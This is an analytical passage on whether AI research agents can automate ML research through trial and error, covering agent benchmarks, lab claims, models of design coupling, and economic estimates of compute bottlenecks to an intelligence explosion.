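FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose changes within a search that people designed. A research agent leaves more of the work to the model. A program runs the model repeatedly and lets it read files, write code and start training runs. In the simplest version, the agent reads the training code and a log of earlier experiments, changes the code, trains a small model for a fixed time and measures the loss on a holdout set. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen, and otherwise restores the old code and tries something else. People work by trial and error in much the same way, so the agents' record in 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence on step 4 of the argument from practice, the claim that automated researchers can carry out the same process.

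### Autoresearch

The best-known agent of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, made famous in March 2026. He used it on nanochat, his small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35. The whole training program was only 630 lines long.

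Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a 12-layer version, and the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer one. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Both models were small, so this is weak evidence about whether the changes would help a model thousands of times larger.

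The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) names two of the faults that the agent found. The code lacked a scaling factor in attention, the operation that sets how much a transformer draws on each earlier word, and regularization (a restraint on the weights) for one group of parameters. These look like oversights, and finding them took more patience than originality, but an expert who had already tuned the code by hand had missed them.

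Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic search for good settings and network designs that companies had used for years. He replied that the older searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a related open project, so some of its ideas came from people. It did a lot more tuning but also added new parts to the network, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

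The criticism matters because agents that only adjust numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond ordinary tuning tools, as the 2026 paper *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* points out.

### Agents against ordinary tuning

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one processor and ran every method three times. Each trial trained a model with about 50 million parameters for five minutes. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

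The ordinary methods could change only 14 hyperparameters. One of these methods was TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization from Bergstra's 2011 paper. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings at random from a distribution centered on its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to which draws did well. Some agents were also limited to the same 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the training code. The table shows the average best score for some of the methods. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

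| Method | Could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the best code-editing agent fell short of the best ordinary method. But the gap was only 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs of TPE, so the result is better described as a draw. That is still a poor result for the agent, which could do everything TPE could and also rewrite the network. The comparison also excluded the time the language models took to write their proposals.

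The agent limited to the 14 settings hardly searched. With each setting scaled from 0 to 1, its average step between trials was 0.06, compared with 0.41 for TPE, and it finished almost where it had started. Two other methods based on language models kept proposing networks too big for the processor's memory and crashed in 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search. The models had access to every earlier crash but apparently did not identify which settings caused them. TPE, which keeps a running statistical summary of its results, crashed in 11% of its trials.

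The models did have knowledge that the ordinary methods lacked. In the hybrid method in the last row of the table, CMA-ES proposes every trial, but in 30% of them the language model is shown the proposal and CMA-ES's current cloud, and may replace the proposal. On one trial in a run with another model, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens, in portions of 61 sequences, and a network with attention that reached far back in the text in every layer. The model changed the numbers to 131,072 and 64, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose short-range attention to save memory. The result was the best so far in that run.

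The model's suggestions were no better on average than the optimizer's own. In the same run, 6 of the model's 88 trials set a new best (about 7%), compared with 18 of the other 187 (nearly 10%). Giving the model more control made the hybrid perform worse. It scored 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials.

A model with only 0.8 billion parameters, choosing just 10% of the trials, reached 0.9744 in two runs, almost as good as the hybrid with Opus. Either a little knowledge is enough, or part of the benefit comes from occasionally jumping to somewhere new, which might not require any knowledge. Replacing the model's suggestions with random jumps would help to distinguish between these explanations.

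On a small task like this, a search that uses no knowledge of neural networks can match a capable agent. This supports step 3, that improving AI does not require understanding it. But as with program searches, people had limited what the search could try. Karpathy had decided which settings his program would have, and Ferreira's team chose a sensible range for each.

### Testing ideas by running them

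Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave language models a wider choice. Some of these researchers had worked on the earlier study in which AI proposals scored well on paper but did badly in practice. To address this, the team ran every idea and showed the model the results. The model describes an idea in words, then writes ten versions of the code change. The system takes the first version that fits the existing program, runs it on a cluster and reports the score.

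They combined this with an evolutionary search that ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each. In the second round, half of the model's ideas combined earlier successes, and the other half had to be new. Later rounds relied more on the successes. On one of the two tasks, the team compared the search with asking GPT-5 for the same number of separate ideas. The search did clearly better, so the model was learning something from the results.

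One task was to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The search started from the standard method, which reached 48.0% accuracy, and raised this to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The search's score is the highest of 500 attempts on the same validation questions, so its 0.6-point lead over the student means little. However, the 21-point gain over the standard method is far too large to be luck.

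Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this result by finding that a simpler learning rule, without two of the standard method's safeguards, worked better in this setup. It then tuned the hyperparameters precisely. Its score stopped improving early.

The other task was to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The best program from the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, not quite doubling the speed. By December 2025, people competing on a public leaderboard had reached 2.1 minutes, 17 times as fast as the starting code. Agents have improved since. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a later and much larger search by the company Prime Intellect, which reported beating its human baseline on this kind of task.

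Si and colleagues also sorted the ideas into hyperparameter changes and algorithmic changes, which needed new code. Most were algorithmic, including 91% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 on the speed task. The algorithmic ideas were riskier. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for that task averaged a loss of 3.89, much worse than the unchanged program's 3.255, while its hyperparameter changes averaged 3.25. Yet its best result, 3.17, came from an algorithmic idea. The models could write plausible ideas but could not predict which ones would work, so they depended on the score to find the few good ones.

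The team then tried to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to have better ideas by rewarding it for good results. The average score rose but the best score did not, which is a problem because a researcher needs one excellent idea more than many adequate ones. During training, the number of ideas that were one of two simple, safe changes rose from 51 to 119 out of every 128. Si and colleagues had not tested whether the ideas from either method help larger models.

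### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published more impressive figures, though outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a large model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

In one test, which is mainly engineering, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, according to the company's posts in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview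 accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup*.

This is a large improvement in less than a year, but it doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's training 52 times as fast. A speedup depends partly on how much room for improvement the original program left. Karpathy's agent saved only 11% on a program that he had already tuned, and AlphaEvolve saved far less on Gemini's training. The human figure also doesn't show what a person could achieve in several weeks.

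Another test is closer to what Anthropic calls research. The company took work sessions in which a human researcher had made a wrong turn, showed Claude each session up to that point and asked what to do next. Mythos Preview improved on the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 22% for the 2024 model. This shows that the models are getting better at choosing the next step, but not that they choose better than people overall, because the test includes only decisions that people got wrong. If a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong, the test covers only those 10 and doesn't measure how often Claude would have gone wrong on the other 90.

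Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

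OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI is therefore claiming to have built an assistant, and a person who intervenes partway through a task may be supplying judgement that the agent lacks.

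Companies also choose which successes to publicise. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing the models does not mention this.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis's team wanted to test agents on research that no program can score. Some developers had done this by submitting AI-written papers for peer review. One of three papers from the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewers disagree a great deal. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

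The team used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The second paper's question was how to detect when a model for tables of numbers is given data that have shifted away from what it can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for its own use and additional money for processors.

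The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the first a 2 and the second a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processor setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem themselves except for one bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in an endless loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the team's own early ideas.

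The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses and interpreted the results. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on shifted data tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

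Both agents had rejected ideas based on small tests, many of them on artificial or hand-picked data. A small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a method improves accuracy by 2 points, but the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The result will pass a one-sided 5% significance test only about one time in six, so an agent that drops every idea after one failure will discard about five out of six such improvements. With 100 times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the test will almost never miss the improvement.

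The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never looked for a better approach, although neither had spent half of its $3,000 budget. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

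A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, ended much the same way. This agent did find real data with a natural shift, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test its best candidate on a larger scale.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The task also required a paper, so an agent whose ideas had all failed could not simply report that it had found nothing. Kirgis and his co-authors disclose that some of the core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, might do better. Still, most of the objections were about reasoning that anyone can check, and the team published the reviews.

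### Where agents succeed and what they know

According to Karpathy, agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Nearly all the clear successes meet this condition. The score was a loss, an accuracy or a running time, and it was available within minutes or hours. The same is true of Anthropic's alignment study of August 2026. Step 4 has good support on such tasks.

The evidence is much weaker for tasks that require deciding what a result means. The two rejected papers count against the agents, but the sessions with wrong turns suggest the agents are improving. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's claim probably mix both types of task, and nobody outside the companies can separate them. Kirgis's team add that they don't know how much of the work behind leading AI models depends on open-ended questions. If Jack Clark is right that most of this work is "meat and potatoes",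 agents could contribute a great deal before they learn to judge such questions well.

The agents work with some understanding. In Ferreira's study, stronger models mostly wrote code that ran out of memory less often, in 5% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 compared with 19% with the smallest model. Some of the ideas in Si's study closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no access to a search engine. They can draw on many recipes and some knowledge of which parts of a network matter. But the models in Si's study were poor at predicting which new idea would work, and Kirgis's agents did not recognise that a failed test had been too small to settle anything. A reliable score can make up for poor predictions, because the agent can run all of its ideas. Failing to recognise a bad test is harder to make up for, because an agent that trusts the result will discard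 good ideas however many it has.

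## Does complexity slow trial and error too?

Complexity can slow trial and error even when it doesn't rely on understanding, because the parts of a complicated system depend on one another. A tinkerer who improves one part may spoil three others, and then has to find a change that suits all four. This problem differs from Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, which slows progress by making each new level of a system harder to understand. An agent that keeps whatever lowers the loss seems to avoid that brake, because it does not have to understand the program it changes.

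### How coupling slows a random search

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how much this matters in a simple model, which they published in final form in 2011. A technology has n parts, each with a cost, and the total cost is the sum. Each part affects d parts, namely itself and d − 1 others. The number d is the design complexity. An attempt to innovate has three steps:

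- Pick a part at random.
- Draw new random costs for that part and for every part that depends on it.
- Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise restore the old ones.

Take a single part whose new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is c, a new draw is lower with probability c, and a successful draw saves c/2 on average. The average change per trial is then

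$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -\,c \times \frac{c}{2} = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

so after many trials the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials. Reaching half the cost takes twice as many trials in total.

When a trial redraws d parts, it succeeds only if their new total cost is lower than the old total, C. The chance of this is C^d/d!, as long as C is at most 1. If three parts cost 0.1 each, their total is 0.3, and a redraw lowers it with probability 0.3³/6, or about once in 222 trials. Once the total has fallen to 0.15, a redraw lowers it only about once in 1,778 trials.

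The model also has a number γ for how hard it is to improve a single part. The chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, so low costs are rarer when γ is larger. The chance that a trial succeeds is then proportional to c^(γd), and each success saves an amount proportional to c. This gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -K c^{\gamma d + 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

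where K is a constant. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many trials. The table shows what this means for γ = 1.

| Design complexity d | Trials needed to halve the cost | Trials needed to cut it to an eighth | Cost after 1,000 times as many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 8 | 1/1,000 |
| 3 | × 8 | × 512 | 1/10 |
| 5 | × 32 | × 32,768 | 1/4 |

In this model, improvement is slower when each change affects more parts. The total number of parts, n, does not appear in the exponent. A technology with a thousand parts takes longer to start improving than one with ten, but it eventually improves at the same rate if each change affects equally few parts.

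Progress never stops either. If the total number of trials doubles every year, the cost halves every γd years, or every three years when γd = 3. Trial and error slows down too, but anyone who can keep multiplying the number of trials can keep improving the technology.

Real designs are more uneven. A part can improve when somebody changes it or another part that affects it, and the easier of the two determines how fast it improves. The slowest part then limits how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and his co-authors simulated a design of seven parts in which one could improve only when at least four parts were redrawn together, while none of the others needed more than two. That part came to dominate the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that no improvements are left to find.

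### What the cost data can show

Engineers have long noticed that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to McNerney and colleagues, the 200th item typically costs 80% as much as the 100th. The model gives a similar figure, 2^(−1/3) or 79%, when γd is 3. They also fitted power laws to the cost histories of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors.

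This is weak support for the role of coupling, because nobody had measured d for any of these technologies. The product γd could be 3 because each change affects three parts, or because the parts are independent and each is hard to improve. The team also rescaled the four histories to give them similar slopes, so their plot compares the shapes of the curves, not the rates of improvement. Production is also only a stand-in for the number of trials. The shape isn't specific to coupling either, since John Muth derived a power law in 1986 from a random search on a single part.

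McNerney's team said their model still needed a real test. In 2017 Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee attempted one using patents from 27 fields of technology. They counted six keywords that tend to indicate interactions between parts, and found that fields whose patents had fewer of them generally improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56. Counting words is a crude measure of coupling, but the result matches the direction the model predicts.

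*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and his co-authors similarly concede that an intelligent designer who knows some science and engineering should do better than random draws.

### When science helps inventors

The model suggests that such knowledge about each part is worth more when several parts have to come out right together. Suppose an inventor knows enough to draw every new cost from the lower half of its range. If the costs to beat already add up to less than a half, each trial becomes 2^d times as likely to succeed, which is twice as likely when d is 1 and 32 times as likely when d is 5.

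Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, looked for this pattern in American patents granted in May and June 1990. The patent office files each invention under one or more subclasses, which the two researchers treated as its components. They measured how easily each component i combines with others:

$$E_i = \frac{\text{number of other subclasses previously combined with } i}{\text{number of earlier patents in } i}$$

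If inventors have used a component in 100 patents and combined it with 80 different subclasses, its E is 0.8. If they have combined it with only 10, its E is 0.1. A patent's coupling is the inverse of the average E of its components, so a patent made up entirely of the first, easier kind of component has a coupling of 1.25, and one made up entirely of the second, more difficult kind has a coupling of 10.

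Fleming and Sorenson then compared patents that cited scientific publications with patents that didn't, counting how often later patents cited each one as a sign of its usefulness. Science helped most when an invention's components were strongly coupled, and little when they were nearly independent. They think science works like a map, leading inventors more directly to useful combinations and away from fruitless ones. It also gives inventors a reason to continue after bad results. The agents in Kirgis's study might have benefited from such a reason, since they dropped promising ideas after one small failed test.

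The measure has an obvious weakness. Inventors may rarely combine two components because the combination is useless or nobody has thought of it, rather than because it is hard to get right. Firms that cite scientific papers may also have better engineers. Still, the finding fits the model, and it explains how craftsmen could improve some technologies for generations without science while getting nowhere with others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* argues that a business such as Dell can do well by improving products made of modular parts, while one such as Apple needs breakthroughs from tightly coupled parts, and understanding the underlying science helps produce them.

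### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist, argued in 2014 that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If so, complexity could slow AI even apart from any problems of understanding or coupling. Naam was arguing against the idea of a hard takeoff, in which each AI designs a smarter one until, within days or minutes, they have left people far behind.

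Suppose that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. Call the intelligence of the whole human team 1, and say that the team manages to build an AI with intelligence 2. If a designer's ability is proportional to its intelligence I, the successor's intelligence I′ follows from

$$I'^2 = 4I$$

The AI with intelligence 2 builds one with intelligence √8, or 2.83, a gain of about 40%. That one builds a successor with 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the first AI. These figures come from the corrected version of Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. The original post said the first AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself.

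The writer Gwern Branwen answered Naam's original calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, pointing out that an AI can at least copy itself, so its successor need not be stupider. Naam's correction deals with that objection, but Gwern's main objection, that the calculation holds computing power fixed, still applies. If each generation has twice the computing power of the one before, and this doubles what it can design, the same rule gives intelligences of 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit. Naam did acknowledge that the graphs in a follow-up post left out new hardware.

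The reply shows that improvement could continue under Naam's assumption, but not that it would be sudden, because someone has to double the computing power each time. Gwern thinks it matters where the improvement ends, not how suddenly it happens. Even in Naam's example, it ends with an AI four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first one.

Gwern also argues that small gains can have large effects. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 should have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, enough to win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Problems that are too hard to solve exactly can also be easy to solve approximately. Programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

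The argument from practice doesn't answer Naam. People improved AI without a theory, but that doesn't tell us how fast the difficulty rises, and Naam's rule would slow even a designer that understood itself perfectly. The result depends heavily on the rule chosen. A post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, assumes that progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, as the diminishing returns in chess might suggest. Under that rule, intelligence grows without limit, but only slightly faster than a straight line.

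Recent evidence on which rule is closest is mixed. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated in September 2026 that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes its finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

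Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. If the finding is right, growing difficulty has not yet slowed Anthropic down overall. The difficulty could still be growing if the company has increased its research effort faster.

### How coupled is a neural network?

The transformer seems to have low coupling. It consists of one kind of block repeated dozens of times, so a developer can improve the block once and copy the change everywhere. Each block adds its output to a running total, so altering one block leaves much of what the others receive unchanged. The 20 improvements from Karpathy's agent added up and carried over to a network twice as deep, which would be unlikely if every part depended closely on every other.

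Coupling is stronger between the network and the way people train it. In the Step Law, changing the amount of training data alters both the best learning rate and the best batch size, so the amount of data has a d of at least 3. Changing the number of parameters alters only the best learning rate, so its d is at least 2. An optimizer's advantage can also depend on model size and batch size, and the parts of the network interact enough to confound ablations.

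But the Step Law also lets a researcher calculate the new learning rate and batch size instead of searching for them, so she has to search over only one thing even though the settings still depend on one another. The rules of μP go further and lower d from 2 to 1 if widening a network would otherwise mean finding a new learning rate as well. In the model (with γ = 1), halving the cost then takes twice as many trials instead of four times as many. Understanding can therefore reduce how much complexity slows trial and error, as well as guide the search. The understanding doesn't have to be correct. Batch normalization made networks work with a wider range of learning rates, although its inventors were probably wrong about why.

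The model may also exaggerate how much complexity slows progress because it redraws costs from scratch, whereas researchers and agents usually make small edits to a program that already works. If each redraw were equally likely to move the costs slightly up or down, about half of all trials would succeed whatever the value of d, and coupling would hardly matter. McNerney and colleagues mention that drawing new designs relative to the current one could change their predictions. But Karpathy's agent succeeded only about once in 35 trials, so edits to a well-tuned program evidently succeed much less than half the time.

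Coupling can also make each trial take longer. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam, the novelist Hertling (2014) imagined an AI that tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that no other ability has got worse. The tests would take 1.4 years if run one after another. If a change could affect hundreds of abilities, the checks might take much longer than the hour he allowed.

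In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the complexity brake to offset much of what AI contributes to its own development. He thinks that adding agents and computing power brings increasing loss and repetition. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam likewise finds that running more agents in parallel helps less and less on harder problems, and suggests that the cause may lie in the structure of machine learning problems. Coupling would be one such cause. If 20 agents each improve the same program separately, 190 pairs of changes might conflict when somebody merges them.

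### Measuring the coupling

A researcher could also use those pairs to measure coupling. She would train the model with none of Karpathy's 20 changes, with each one alone and with every pair, which makes 211 runs. The share of pairs whose joint gain differs from the sum of the separate gains would show how often one improvement depends on another. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, the 211 runs would take less than 15 hours, though she would have to repeat them to separate real interactions from chance.

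She could estimate d itself by changing one part, retuning all the others and counting how many of their best settings change. Repeating this for every part would fill in a design structure matrix, a table engineers use to record which parts of a product are affected by a change to each part. McNerney and colleagues show one for a car brake system with 13 components. They warn that d depends on how finely one divides the product into parts, so she would have to divide two networks in the same way to compare them. Wen's team has already filled in a small part of such a table in its optimizer benchmark, by finding which of each optimizer's settings had to change with scale.

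Companies could then check whether coupling slows automated research, using their records of how much agents gained after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trials on different parts of their systems. If the model is right, gains should slow down sooner on the parts with a higher measured d. The agents would have to stay the same, since better agents would propose better changes and hide the slowdown. Even in a careful test, the formula might fit only roughly, because the model treats the loss as a sum of separate contributions from each part, which it isn't. And a table measured on small networks might be wrong for large ones, where each entry would take far more compute to check.

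## Is the scarce input thought or experiments?

If people improved AI mainly by trial and error, as the argument from practice holds, progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run, and every experiment takes computing power. Suppose a company had the 100 million automated researchers that Aschenbrenner estimates, and enough processors to complete 1,000 serious experiments a day. Each researcher could run one experiment about every 270 years. Most would add nothing unless they could learn something without an experiment or choose much better experiments.

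### How much can extra researchers add?

Economists describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs, here compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, which can be human or artificial:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is research output and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

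Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, and a company multiplies its labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. The table shows other cases.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
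| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps output no matter how many researchers there are. The cap also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5, lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the cap from 2 to 10.

The column for doubled labour shows why σ is hard to measure. A company that doubled its staff would raise its output by between 33% and 46%, depending on σ, and it would need a very precise measure of research output to tell which value of σ applied. The differences in output become large only at increases in labour that no company has ever tried with people.

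Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into a model of AI that improves itself:

$$\dot{A} = \theta\,A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it rises and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed research effort produces ever slower percentage growth in A. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Once AI systems can do the research, better algorithms let the same processors run more of those systems, so L grows along with A.

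Whether growth can then speed up indefinitely without new hardware depends on σ. If σ is above 1, it can when φ + λ > 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because a fixed team of humans could then have produced the same acceleration. With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and equal weights, for example, growth speeds up indefinitely only when σ is above 1.

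### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using headcounts, pay, processor rental prices and estimates of training compute. They inferred how replaceable researchers are from how companies respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it becomes ten times cheaper, their formula predicts that compute per employee will rise by a factor of 10^σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies a rise of about 380-fold and would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

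But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried another version, in which K is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

The two versions give different answers because one uses the price of arithmetic, which fell, and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose. For example, if arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, that run costs 100 times as much. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they did so because computing was getting cheaper, they were using it in place of people. If it was getting more expensive,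 they probably could not do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could bias both estimates. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so in the version that uses that number, one of the two inputs never varies. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

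Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results. But in one check, they calculated compute prices differently and their higher estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to say whether labour and compute are substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with seven others, calls their findings inconclusive.

### Can smaller experiments loosen the limit?

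Tom Davidson argues that compute limits AI progress less than it seems to, in what he describes as a rough research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value would cap AI progress at about six times its current speed. Davidson finds such a low cap implausible because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every piece of code, while a factory has few comparable options.

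He adds that the manufacturing studies typically observed only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, so applying their results to a hundredfold change is a guess. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median guess was six times.

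Davidson's most important point is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The obvious reply is that researchers need experiments on models close to the frontier. If the company also uses the efficiency gains to train a better frontier model, those experiments have to use more capable models too, so the gains don't let researchers run more of them.

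Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI processors. Progress did not slow, which is good evidence that it doesn't strictly depend on such experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because research staff and total compute were also growing fast.

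Other researchers doubt that small runs can reveal the gains that matter most. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, described his team's work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He reports that, roughly, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. That fits the history of the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models.

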